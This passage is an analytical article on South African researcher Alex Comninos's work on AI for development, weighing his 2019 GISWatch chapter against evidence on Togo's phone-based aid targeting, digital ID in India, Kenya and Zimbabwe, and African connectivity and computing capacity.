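# Alex Comninos on African perspectives and Global South concerns in AI governance

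## Alex Comninos's work and his view of AI for development

Alex Comninos is a South African researcher on internet policy. Between 2018 and about 2021 he also wrote and spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa and the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He focused mainly on AI for development (AI4D), the use of AI for goals such as better health, farming, schooling and public services in poorer countries. With two co-authors he argued that AI can both speed up and hinder human development, and that it changes who holds power in international development.

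### Career and publications

The fullest account of Comninos's career is a staff profile by Research ICT Africa, a research organisation in Cape Town, which describes him as a researcher on Africa's readiness to use AI beneficially. The profile is undated, so it is more reliable for his past posts than for his current one. He has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Cape Town, worked at Research ICT Africa as a researcher and network coordinator in 2008 and 2009, and later returned. He was also the South Africa analyst for *Freedom on the Net*, a survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House. He studied the mobile operator MTN for Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies on their respect for users' rights, and consulted for the World Bank.

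A few institutions recur in this record. In a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, Research ICT Africa (2024) says it has spent two decades doing research to support digital policies that fit African conditions. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), of which Comninos is a member, is an international network of civil society groups that does research and advocacy on online rights. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. A Best Practice Forum is an IGF working group that collects experience on one subject through the year, presents a draft to the annual meeting and then publishes a report.

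Global Information Society Watch, or GISWatch, is a series of books on the internet and human rights. APC published the 2019 edition, *Artificial intelligence*, with the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and the Swedish aid agency Sida. The edition contains 40 country reports, three regional reports and eight thematic reports, and its editors present it as a view of AI from the Global South.

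Comninos worked on internet rights and security before he turned to AI. In *The liability of internet intermediaries in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda*, Comninos (2012) examined when the law should hold a company responsible for content that other people post or send through it. He argued that such companies need protection. APC commissioned the paper, and Google, which has an interest in the answer, supported it. *A cyber security agenda for civil society* (Comninos, 2013) and *Cyber security, civil society and vulnerability in an age of communications surveillance* (Comninos and Seneque, 2014) then discussed threats such as malware and state surveillance, and what civil society should do about them.

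His earliest traceable statements on AI date from 14 November 2018, when he moderated a panel in Paris for the Best Practice Forum on AI, big data and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data). In the transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *BPF Artificial Intelligence, Big Data & Internet of Things* (2018), he steps out of the moderator's role to speak for himself about cloud computing in Africa. In April 2019 he invited subscribers of the Kenya ICT Action Network's mailing list to an online meeting of the same forum. The invitation is preserved in Otieno's reply, *UN IGF Best Practice Forum on IoT, Big Data and AI* (2019). It mostly sets out the group's agenda, and he writes "we" even when expressing the hope of drawing in people from outside the usual IGF circle.

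The longest statement of Comninos's views on AI for development is *Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development* (2019), a chapter in that year's GISWatch book. He wrote it with Emily Shobana Muller of Imperial College London and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Nairobi, so its views belong to all three. On 28 November 2019 he co-moderated the Best Practice Forum's next annual session, but Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on IoT, big data, and AI* (2019) reports only the panellists' examples and no opinion of his. *AI in Africa Policy Project*, a one-paragraph project summary by Sey, Govan-Vassen and colleagues, lists Comninos as the fourth of four authors. It is undated but cites an index from 2020.

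This record is small, consisting of a chapter of at most eight pages, one paragraph, some remarks from the chair and an email. Searches for his website, his podcast CYBERnyama and the research group VOUS.AI, and through recent news and research papers, found nothing later by him on AI. Research ICT Africa has continued to work on AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, including Scott Timcke of that organisation but not Comninos. It is unclear whether Comninos still holds the views he put his name to in 2019.

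### The position of the 2019 chapter

Comninos and his co-authors describe the idea that technology can both help and harm as an old one. They say people are now relearning that the human layers of a technical system matter as much as the technology when it moves from one country to another. In their account, harm arises when a system is biased, reaches only some of the people who need it, or violates their rights, in a society that is already unequal and where private firms drive much of the innovation. A technically sound system can therefore still do harm. For example, even a perfectly accurate disease model may widen the gap in health care if only private clinics can pay for it.

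Comninos and his co-authors also hold both decision makers and engineers responsible. Decision makers have to adopt AI within laws that protect people, and the engineers who build the systems should be guided by human rights principles and data protection rules. Comninos's earlier work on cybersecurity contains a somewhat similar idea. Introducing an interview with him for APC, Finnegan reported the argument that governments, militaries, intelligence agencies and companies were steering the debate, and that civil society had to take part on an equal footing. In 2019, Comninos and his co-authors wanted the people whom AI affects most to join the discussion from the beginning.

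The 2019 chapter's claim that AI has benefits and dangers still holds, partly because it is hard to dispute. London Business School's *AI for Africa* (2026), the report of a roundtable, makes a similar case that AI could raise productivity and bring more people into the economy, but with difficulties in employment, infrastructure and regulation. The chapter's bolder claim is that AI alters "the structures of power in international development". Donors once depended on national statistics offices for data on poor populations but can now get it from companies, and digital ID (official identity systems that store personal records electronically, often with fingerprints or face images) involves companies in the work of the state.

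### Seventeen goals, two columns

The chapter centres on a table organised by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets for 2030 that range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. For each goal, the table lists ways AI could help to reach it, alongside challenges and harms. Under clean energy, for instance, AI can forecast demand and help to run electricity grids, but training a single large language model could emit more carbon dioxide than an average American car does in its lifetime, including its manufacture.

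One opportunity to reduce poverty is in lending, where machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, can estimate whether a person will repay a loan. This is useful to people with no credit history, about whom a bank otherwise knows little. Computer vision and biometrics can help states give official identity to people who lack it. Images and mobile phone records can also show where poor people live, so that aid can reach them. For this last use, the authors cite a 2015 article in *Science* by Joshua Blumenstock, Gabriel Cadamuro and Robert On, who predicted wealth from phone records. Such a method starts with a survey that measures the wealth of a sample of subscribers. A model learns which patterns of phone use are associated with wealth or poverty, then estimates the wealth of the many subscribers who were not surveyed.

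The harms column covers only part of this. Digital ID gives states and others more opportunity to watch people in real time, and governments are introducing it in countries where data protection law is weak or absent. The remaining entry, that research has failed to map poverty for areas small enough to be useful to policy, is a limit on the benefit rather than a harm. The column lists no harm for lending, which is odd, because a model trained on past loans can go on refusing the groups that lenders refused before. The authors write in the row on inequality that biased design and training data perpetuate prejudice, but they do not apply this to credit.

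Health has the longest list of uses. AI can help explain disease outbreaks, track how infections spread, monitor preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure), support doctors' decisions and speed up the search for drugs. Chatbots can also answer patients' questions, as in MomConnect, a South African service for mothers. But the authors warn of a new divide between people who have AI-driven care and people who do not, and of the use of patients' data without safeguards. They add that AI may be affecting mental health in ways that researchers have barely begun to understand.

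They also worry that AI could replace staff in health services that are already short of people because trained workers emigrate. They make this point in a table cell, which is too small for the argument it needs. Where a clinic has no doctor, software that does part of a doctor's work displaces nobody and may be the only help available. The danger is more plausible over time, if a health ministry treats the software as a reason not to train or keep staff. Whether that happens depends on budgets and hiring, and the chapter has no evidence on either.

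The row on hunger lists identifying plant diseases as a use of machine learning. The paper's example is cassava, a staple food in West Africa, for which researchers built a diagnostic model that runs on a mobile phone. AI can also work with soil sensors to analyse conditions on a farm as they change. The harm listed is unequal access. Much of this work is commercial and creates jobs, but smallholders who cannot afford the technology fall further behind farmers who can. A farmer who already owns a suitable phone needs no further equipment to photograph a sick leaf, but soil sensors are a separate purchase.

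Farming appears again under the goal for life on land, where the harm is displacement. Factory farms, and data-driven companies such as Amazon that move into the food supply chain, push out rural farmers and street food sellers and turn soil and water into private property. Amazon's entry into the food trade is a much larger change than the introduction of a crop-yield model, and AI is only one part of it, so a government could ban every AI tool in agriculture and still face most of this problem.

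These harms call for different remedies. An enforced data protection law addresses missing safeguards, but it does not help the smallholder who cannot buy a sensor or the food hawker who loses customers to a platform. The chapter's conclusion still leans towards legal remedies. It recommends that every nation adopt a strong regulatory framework, and it discusses data protection at length. It also names connectivity, literacy and the price of data as obstacles to access, but it proposes nothing for displaced workers.

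### How much the table proves

The table's title describes its entries as examples, which is the right way to read them. The paper gives no rule for choosing the entries and no figures for how often a benefit or harm occurs, how large it is, or how many people it affects. An entry shows at most that somebody has built or proposed such a system, or that such a harm has happened or could happen. The similar length of the two columns therefore doesn't show that the benefits and harms are similar in size.

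The table also has more references for opportunities (25) than for harms (nine). Nine of its 17 rows give no reference for the harms they name, including the rows on poverty, health and hunger. The chapter's main text fills this gap for digital ID, with cases from India, Kenya and Zimbabwe, but not for the smallholders or the health workers. Five of the nine references for harms are to other reports in the same GISWatch edition.

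The table has more references for AI's benefits than for its harms, but this doesn't mean the benefits are better established. In GISWatch's *Introduction* (2019), written for the same book, the lawyer Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19 calls the public benefits of machine learning "often conjectural" and says that its effect on rights is becoming steadily clearer. The table supports her view. Apart from a few working services, such as MomConnect and Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing vessels, the references for opportunities are largely technical papers, reviews and policy reports about what AI can do. Several of the harms come from systems already in use. In Poland, algorithms that calculate social benefits discriminated against mothers, people with disabilities and rural citizens, and in India, smart sanitation projects reinforced caste bias.

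Many rows also pair a benefit with a harm from an unrelated system. The oceans row lists software that detects overfishing opposite AI for underwater oil and gas drilling. A fisheries ministry considering the software learns nothing about its risks from the drilling example. In the poverty row, digital ID appears in both columns, because the register that people use to claim benefits also lets officials track them. The table would be more useful if more rows showed such trade-offs within a single system.

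Some entries have little to do with the Global South. The evidence on inequality comes from Poland and from street images of four British cities, and the row on industry is partly about home-sharing and its effect on housing costs. The chapter contains no study comparing harvests and incomes on farms that use a disease model with those on similar farms that do not, which would be needed to show that AI helps or harms smallholders. Testing its effects on lending would require data on who gets loans, who repays and which applicants the model rejects, broken down by group, and the chapter has no study of that kind either.

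The table also gives little support to the claim about power. In the last row, on partnerships, the authors write that AI increases the role of the private sector in development, but they cite no source. They argue for this claim in the other half of the chapter, pointing to the data that mobile operators and internet companies hold and to the firms that help run national identity systems.

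## Who controls data about people in the Global South

In their GISWatch chapter, Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u begin their argument about power with the cost of public statistics. Governments need regular, reliable figures to plan economic policy, and they have traditionally got them from surveys and censuses, often with foreign aid. This work requires money and trained staff year after year, and small budgets, long distances and poor transport make it difficult in much of the Global South.

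Donors can get data from mobile phones more cheaply than from a statistics office. Every mobile operator holds supply-side data, which is data a company collects while providing a service, such as records of when and where a subscriber made a call. Comninos and his co-authors object that researchers and policymakers rely on this data with few household surveys to check it against. They doubt that it represents everyone fairly, and they think that services built on it may reach people unequally. The companies that hold the data also gain a role in development policy.

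They take this last step from *In the name of Development* (2015), where Linnet Taylor and Dennis Broeders argued that partnerships with governments and donors were turning companies into development actors. Taylor and Broeders also described "data doubles", digital representations of a society or territory that exist alongside national statistics and sometimes replace them. For example, a poverty map made from phone records is a data double of the statistics office's map. If the office's map is ten years old, a ministry may well use only the double, even though it covers a phone operator's customers rather than the country's residents.

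A footnote in the chapter explains one way such data can mislead. Researchers estimate how many people have phones from figures that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gathers from operators. These figures often include inactive SIM cards, and many people own several cards to save money. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 60 own a phone and 30 of those 60 use two SIM cards, so the operators count 90 active SIMs. A planner who counts each SIM as a person would conclude that 90% of adults have a phone, when only 60% do, and would miss 30 of the 40 adults without one.

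The gap in Togo was larger than in this example. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.84 million active numbers on the country's two networks in late 2018. Estimates of the adult population ran from 3.7 to 4.4 million, so there were at least 110 numbers for every 100 adults. Yet only 65% of people in a 2018–2019 national survey owned a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women did.

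### Phone records and emergency cash in Togo

Togo is a good test of the chapter's argument because its government used company data to decide who got money. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, which made emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. People registered and received the money by mobile phone. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had no information on wealth, so it began with informal workers around the capital, whom it could find in the voter roll. For a later round in the countryside, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and the researchers.

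The government first limited the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, using a machine learning model's estimates of the wealth of each small area from satellite images. The researchers then used answers about possessions and households from a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers to estimate how poor each one was. They trained a second model on those answers and the phone records, and used it to score every subscriber. The budget covered 29% of the people who registered in those cantons.

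Aiken and colleagues then simulated several methods of choosing recipients for the rural programme and for a hypothetical nationwide one, and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss.

| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
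| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Full registry of households (hypothetical) | – | 37–46% |

The phone method cut these errors by 4 to 21% compared with choosing recipients by place. It made 9 to 35% more errors than a full registry would have, but Togo had no such registry and no time to build one. The method was therefore a reasonable emergency measure, although it missed about half of the poorest people. In the nationwide simulation, paying farm workers did slightly better. The rural figures are also less reliable than they look, because the survey there did not measure what people consumed, and the researchers instead judged poverty by a formula that explains about 48% of the variation in consumption.

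These error rates cover only people with phones. Applicants needed both a SIM card and a voter card to register. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. In the national survey, households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none. Company data therefore tends to miss the poorest, as Comninos and his co-authors feared.

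The results on discrimination are more favourable to the method. Among phone users, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and it did not significantly exclude particular ethnic groups. Choosing people by where they lived caused the largest imbalances between groups. In Togo, unequal phone ownership looks like a bigger problem than bias in the model.

The results also support the chapter's view that national statistics remain essential. The researchers needed a survey to train the model, and its precision fell by 10 to 14% when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. That loss is nearly as large as the model's gain over choosing by place. A government that stopped doing surveys because it had phone data would soon have a less precise model.

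Newer evidence suggests that Togo was a favourable case. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) ran the same analysis in four countries. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none) was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The samples explain part of the difference, since the Afghan one covered 528 rural households in a single province. But even in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the models did worse within rural areas than across the whole country, and aid programmes often have to choose among people who are all rural and poor. Phone records were also bad at predicting food security, which matters in a famine. Those correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.17.

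The four-country study leaves out people without phones. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, repeats a warning from research in Afghanistan that programmes of this kind may miss the most marginalised people in places where few people own a phone.

### Who held the data in Togo

Control over the data in Togo was more divided than Comninos and his co-authors' account of growing corporate power would suggest. The programme depended on the two operators to supply the records. The government set the aims and chose the number of cantons. But researchers, several of them at American universities, built the model and kept the data on university servers under a plan that a committee of the University of California, Berkeley, had approved.

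This arrangement resembles one that Laura Mann criticises in *Left to Other Peoples' Devices*. She argues that many "data for development" projects extract data from organisations in Africa for experts in rich countries to analyse, and justify this by their humanitarian purpose. In Togo the purpose was real, and millions of dollars reached people in need. Even so, a country that depends on a foreign team to retrain its model has limited control over its own welfare system.

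The researchers asked phone survey respondents for permission before matching their answers to their records, but the finished model scored every subscriber on the networks, not only those they had asked. They replaced phone numbers with codes, but acknowledged that others can often re-identify some of the people in such data.

For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues interviewed 124 people in rural Togo between 2021 and 2023 and asked 32 of them specifically about data privacy. The villagers spoke mainly of shame, jealousy and autonomy, and less of the surveillance and centralised power that worry experts. A neighbour learning that they received money may be a more immediate problem for them than a ministry holding their data.

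These interviews do not refute the experts. In the first round, many participants did not know what phone records contain, and some thought that operators also recorded the content of calls, so the researchers had to develop pictures to explain the records. Two of the authors, Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, had also helped design the selection method, so they were not outsiders to it. Still, the interviews suggest that a privacy law written only with states and companies in mind would miss part of what the people concerned want to keep private.

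### The case for digital ID

The chapter's other example of changing power is digital ID, which Comninos and his co-authors treat as a use of AI because computer vision helps match faces and fingerprints. They make a serious case for digital ID. People without identity papers struggle to get government services, enrol their children in school, find work or borrow money. Almost 40% of people over 15 in low-income countries have no ID, and the poorest are the least likely to have one. States also need to know who is entitled to social protection, such as cash grants, insurance or child benefits, which about 2.1 billion people in the developing world receive in some form.

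They worry that if people must be on a new register to receive anything at all, those who are already excluded could get nothing. The register also collects a large amount of personal data that companies may want.

### India: an error about Aadhaar

Aadhaar is India's system of 12-digit identity numbers, which the state links to fingerprints and other personal data and uses to deliver welfare. Comninos and his co-authors write that only residents in the National Register of Citizens can get an Aadhaar number, and that refugees and stateless people cannot. The claim about the register is wrong. Masiero (2019), whom they cite, explains in *A new layer of exclusion* that enrolment depends on residence and has never required citizenship.

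Official documents support Masiero's account. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issue of Aadhaar Cards to Unauthorised Foreign Nationals* (2025), an answer to parliament, states that a person who has lived in India for at least 182 days in the past 12 months is eligible. UIDAI, which runs the scheme, gives the same rule for foreigners in *I am Foreign National residing in India; am I eligible for Aadhaar*. The remark about refugees is closer to the truth in practice. The Government of Goa's *List of Supporting Document for Aadhaar Enrolment and Update* includes a foreign passport with a valid visa, which many refugees do not have.

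The mistake probably comes from events in Assam, a north-eastern state with a long history of conflict over migration from Bangladesh. In August 2019 the authorities there published an updated citizens' register that left out more than 1.9 million people. Masiero quotes an unnamed official who told the magazine *India Today* that people who could not prove their citizenship would not get an Aadhaar number anywhere in the country. Masiero treated this as a threat that contradicted the law, but the chapter presents it as the rule for all of India.

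Later events in Assam nevertheless came close to what the chapter warned about. *Assam Cabinet halts Aadhaar issuance for those above 18 years* (Das, 2026) reports that the biometric data of more than 900,000 people remained locked after the register was updated. They could not get Aadhaar cards until the central government unlocked the data in September 2024. The state's chief minister then said that there was "no correlation" between the two systems. In June 2026 he announced that Assam would stop issuing Aadhaar cards to most adults, to prevent illegal immigrants from getting them. Some disadvantaged groups can still enrol until April 2027, and officials can approve exceptional cases. The legal rule was therefore more generous than the chapter claimed, but people in Assam still went years without a card.

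The chapter's account of who runs Aadhaar was also out of date by 2019. It relies on a 2015 work by Taylor and Broeders for the statements that private companies collect and store the data day to day and that the scheme has little legal framework. India passed a law on Aadhaar in 2016.

A South African case that the chapter leaves out is better evidence of what companies can do with such data. Adams (2022) writes in *AI in Africa* that South Africa hired Cash Paymaster Services in 2012 to pay social grants through a digital ID system. Its parent company, Net1, had access to the data of about 18 million recipients and used it to sell them loans. Net1 took the repayments directly from their grants, leaving some people with little or nothing each month.

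### Kenya: the courts step in

Kenya's scheme was called Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". A 2019 bill proposed a central database, a number for each person and a card that people would have to carry to get services. The biometric data could include fingerprints, hand and earlobe shape, eye patterns and voice. The government had also wanted to collect DNA and GPS coordinates, but in April 2019 the High Court temporarily barred it from doing so and from making the card compulsory.

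Comninos and his co-authors worry most about communities such as the Nubians, Shona and Makonde, whose members go through long vetting before they can get identity papers. If people need existing papers to get a new card, those without them lose access to more services than before. The scheme also recorded ethnicity, which is sensitive in Kenya.

The courts later enforced something close to the chapter's recommendation. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the scheme could go ahead only with a comprehensive legal framework, and that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was unconstitutional. In October 2021 it quashed the roll-out of the cards because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as the Data Protection Act of 2019 required. President William Ruto's government introduced a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. The High Court suspended it that December, then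 lifted the suspension in February 2024.

### Zimbabwe: a claim with thin evidence

Comninos and his co-authors write that, under an agreement with China, Zimbabwe shared its national ID database with CloudWalk, a Chinese company, to train face recognition software. This would be an especially bad use of an identity register, since people who gave their photographs to get an ID card had no say in whether those photographs were used to train a foreign company's product.

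But the source for the claim is a May 2018 Quartz Africa news report, published only weeks after the first press reports of the deal. The chapter doesn't give the date of the transfer, the number of records or the terms of the contract. This is reasonable evidence that the two sides had agreed to cooperate, but much weaker evidence that the whole database was transferred.

### Data protection before roll-out

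Comninos and his co-authors conclude from these cases that states should consider privacy when introducing digital ID and social protection and, where possible, put data protection frameworks in place first. They also want states to build the capacity to enforce these frameworks. In their view, data protection is not a luxury and need not conflict with development.

The rule is sensible, and it can work when a court is willing to stop a government, as happened in Kenya. It would also have been the right protection for South African grant recipients, whose data the contractor's parent company used for its own purpose. But at least in the short run, the rule has a drawback for people with no ID, because if they have to wait two years for a law and a regulator, they also wait two years for whatever the ID would have brought them. The words "where possible" allow for exceptions in such cases,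 but an impatient government could easily use them as an excuse not to wait.

Data protection also does little to prevent exclusion. It can limit what the state does with a Nubian applicant's fingerprints, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no birth certificate. To include that person, a government has to accept other evidence of identity or keep services open to people without an ID card. This exclusion has little to do with AI, because the same document requirements would keep these people off a paper register.

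Research ICT Africa later examined AI's role in digital ID in a policy paper, AI4D's *Digital and Biometric Identity Systems*, which gives the organisation's view rather than Comninos's. The paper argues that AI worsens risks that ID systems already have, including biased exclusion, surveillance and unclear accountability. Its two case studies, on face recognition in Ghana and language software in South Africa, had only loose links to national registers. AI may therefore enter digital ID through particular services first, which a law on the national register would not necessarily cover.

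### The difference from Birhane's "algorithmic colonisation"

In the chapter's table of development goals, the row on inequality opens with a hopeful quotation: "Data can help bridge inequalities that plague every social, political, and economical sphere." It comes from *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, a 2019 essay in Real Life by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. The chapter drops the words "the huge" before "inequalities". The sentence states Birhane's own view, but as a concession, and a reader who knew only the quotation would take Birhane for an optimist. Birhane immediately says that the benefits are not the subject, and spends the rest of the essay on the harm that companies do when they treat people as a source of data.

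Birhane (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that colonial states took control by force, whereas technology companies now do it by owning the digital infrastructure and defining which problems need solving. In Birhane's view, talk of "mining" people for data repeats the colonial idea that human beings are raw material. Birhane rejects this business model but not AI itself, and praises a Kenyan researcher's model for diagnosing cassava disease.

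Comninos and his co-authors also warn against moving technology from one country to another in a spirit of "technological evangelicalism". But they do not discuss data extraction or digital colonialism, and they mention colonialism only in connection with Kenya's borders. They list machine learning for small loans as an opportunity, while Birhane argues that digital lenders profit from keeping poor Africans in debt. They also praise the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African AI researchers, for building skills. In the 2019 essay, Birhane names the same event as typical of conferences that hardly discuss ethics.

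Comninos and his co-authors think good laws can make company data serve the public, while Birhane sees the pursuit of profit itself as the problem. Net1's loans to grant recipients fit Birhane's account well, but Novissi does not. In Novissi, a government used company records to give money to poor people, and who received it did not depend on the operators' profits or on selling a product.

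## Infrastructure, skills and readiness for AI in Africa

In the conclusion of their GISWatch chapter, Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u expect AI to meet the same obstacles as earlier digital technologies. They write that connectivity, literacy and the price of data limit internet use and will also limit "any benefits from AI". The data protection laws they recommend do little for people who cannot get online.

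Not every use of AI requires the people it serves to be online. Togo's government used satellite images to find its poorest cantons, and this worked whether or not the people there had an internet connection. A clinic with one connected computer could also use diagnostic software for patients who have never been online. The obstacles matter most for services that people use themselves, such as chatbots and tutoring software.

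### Coverage, prices and phones

The share of Africans without mobile broadband coverage fell from 25% in 2019 to 9% in 2026, according to figures from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reported in allAfrica's *Only 9 Percent of Africans Now Remain Outside Internet Coverage* (2026). Another 63% have coverage but do not use mobile internet. In November, GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026) gave similar figures, with 92% of people covered and 28% using mobile internet on their own device.

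The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also counts people who go online on someone else's device, so its figure is a little higher. The ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use in Africa at 36%, the lowest of any region and about half the world average. The ITU's Africa region leaves out most of North Africa.

Mobile data is still expensive in Africa. The ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile plan with two gigabytes of data there at 4.2% of average income in 2024, more than double the UN Broadband Commission's target of 2%. Someone who earns half the average would pay more than 8%. According to the ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025), subscribers in low-income economies worldwide spend about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile broadband as those in rich countries.

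In the newest figures, the poorest countries still seem far from the target. ITU (2026) reports a median price of 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, most of which are in Africa, against 1.2% worldwide. People in low-income countries use about 3.4 gigabytes of data a month per subscription, compared with 20 in rich countries. ITU (2025) found that where data costs a larger share of income, fewer people are online and each subscriber uses less. Poverty itself may explain part of this, since poor countries also have fewer phones and less electricity.

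Comninos and his co-authors do not include the price of phones in their list, but the GSMA names it as a significant barrier to getting online, along with weak digital skills and a lack of local content. In April 2025 South Africa removed a 9% tax on smartphones costing less than 2,500 rand, and monthly sales of basic smartphones rose from about 250,000 in March 2025 to about 460,000 in February 2026. The GSMA lobbies for such tax cuts, and its comparison is weak because some buyers may have waited in March for the tax to end. Still, the rise is large enough to suggest that price was keeping some people offline.

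AI may change the role of literacy more than the chapter suggests. A person who cannot read a web page could ask a question aloud and hear the answer, which earlier internet services rarely allowed. This helps only if the software works in their language, and they would still need a phone and data.

### Comninos on the cloud

Comninos's own remarks at the 2018 IGF session were about computing power. He was answering, as a South African, a remote participant's question that is garbled in the captions but that a panellist took to be about the particular challenges facing Africa. He said that sixty years earlier, a person who wanted to work on AI had to take punch cards to a research institute and buy time on its mainframe, a large computer that many people shared. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, he compared the cloud to that mainframe and added that the cloud raises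 its own concerns about privacy, human rights and access.

The comparison is good because in both cases people rent time on a machine that someone else controls. They avoid the cost of buying it, but the owner sets the price and can turn them away. But mainframe users usually knew where the computer was and who ran it, while a cloud customer in Nairobi may be using a machine in Ireland that belongs to an American company. Comninos thought the challenge would be whether cloud services were "hosted and domiciled in Africa".

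He did not explain "domiciled". It could refer to where the machines are, whose law applies to them or who owns them, and these can involve different countries. Comninos said that Amazon's cloud service was conceived in Cape Town but that Africa was only now getting the services. Amazon opened a group of data centres in Cape Town in 2020. South African law applies to these machines, for example, but their owner is American. Under a US law of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data from an American company even if it stores the data abroad. If a hospital moved its records from Amazon's servers in Ireland to those in Cape Town, the records would still be within reach of American courts.

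A locally owned provider can offer more independence. Launch Base Africa's *It's no longer about the rack space* (2025) lists Safaricom Cloud in Kenya and Paratus in Namibia among companies whose services fit local rules better. Billing in local currency also helps, because a start-up that earns shillings and pays in dollars can see its costs jump when the shilling falls. But a local provider may still be partly foreign-owned. One of Safaricom's main shareholders is South Africa's Vodacom, which Britain's Vodafone controls.

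Despite these concerns, Comninos saw a chance to "leap frog" some of the obstacles to powerful computing. Leapfrogging means skipping a stage that other countries went through, as people did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline. Similarly, a university that could not afford a supercomputer might rent a few hours on one.

### The replies from Micek and Nelson

Peter Micek of the digital rights organisation Access Now was more worried, partly about how much electricity and water new data centres would use, perhaps in places badly suited to them. He thought data protection mattered even more, and was perhaps more pressing in Africa than in some other regions. The African Union had a treaty on the subject, the Malabo Convention, but few countries had ratified it and fewer had put it into national law.

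So far, limited electricity has held back data centres in Africa more than data centres have strained the grid. Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) identifies electricity availability as the main constraint on their growth, particularly in South Africa. According to a 2026 World Economic Forum article, data centres have not yet overwhelmed African power systems. Those in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa have a combined capacity of less than 500 megawatts, less than France had in 2024. That could change quickly if African demand grows from about 400 megawatts to between 1,500 and 2,200 by 2030, as McKinsey estimates in a figure the article cites. National totals are also a poor guide to pressure on water supplies, because a data centre draws on the supply of a particular town.

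Mike Nelson of Cloudflare, an American internet company, thought that because Africa was building infrastructure for the first time, it could start with the newest technology, such as wireless networks and bridges with sensors. He also saw an advantage in its young workforce, which was willing to try new things. Nelson had a commercial reason to be hopeful, since Cloudflare had eight data centres in Africa and was planning more.

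Nelson was right about wireless, which is how coverage spread so fast. But according to the ITU, 5G, the newest wireless technology, reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and only 4% in low-income ones. By building late, poor countries have mostly gained cheaper and older wireless networks, which are still much better than none.

### Computing power for AI

Estimates of Africa's data centre capacity vary. Okonji (2026), in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*, cites the analyst Guy Zibi's estimate of 500 to 600 megawatts. The Africa Data Centres Association counts 360 megawatts in use, 238 under construction and 656 planned, according to ITWeb. It puts this at 0.6% of the world's capacity, on a continent with about a fifth of the world's people. The association expects Africa's share to stay about the same even if companies build everything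 they have announced, because other regions are building too.

Megawatts measure the power a data centre can supply to its computers, not how much AI work those computers can do. Zibi's estimate for AI is lower. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* reports that Africa has about 0.2% of the world's AI computing resources. Per person, that is roughly a hundredth of the world average.

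This alone does not refute Comninos's hope of leapfrogging, since the cloud lets people use computers located elsewhere. Africans' actual use of the cloud is a better test, and Zibi puts Africa's share of worldwide public cloud use at only about 0.3%. Africa produces around 3% of the world's economic output, so its cloud use is low even for its income. African researchers and companies can now rent computing power that they could never have bought, as Comninos expected, but so far they rent very little.

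Cost is one likely reason. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* calls the high price of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips AI needs, a major hurdle for African developers. It also argues for more local data centres, because relying on a small number of undersea cables causes delays and makes outages more damaging for the continent. Delays matter less for AI than for many other services, since a developer who spends three days training a model will not notice an extra fifth of a second. A broken cable, however, would stop the work.

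In another article, the World Economic Forum warns that new African data centres could stand empty without affordable GPUs, relevant data and enough customers. The company Cassava Technologies has tried to supply the chips by opening a centre in South Africa with thousands of GPUs. AlgeriaTech describes it as a place for inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. The centre therefore brings the use of AI closer to African customers, but they may still depend on models from elsewhere.

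Kenya illustrates the difference between using AI and having AI capability. Kenyans who are online make heavy use of ChatGPT and other chatbots built by American companies. A student who gets help with an essay benefits wherever the model was trained, but high use gives Kenya little say over the product. If a company raises its prices, withdraws from the country or neglects the Kikuyu language, Kenyan users can only complain or switch to another foreign chatbot. A country with its own capability would have people to adapt a model to local needs, computers to run it on and the money to keep doing both.

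### Skills and the Deep Learning Indaba

Comninos and his co-authors say it is essential to build skills so that the people who care most about human development can work on AI. They also want closer contact between the research institutions that develop AI and the political bodies that can fund its use. Without that contact, a good crop disease model may be published but never used.

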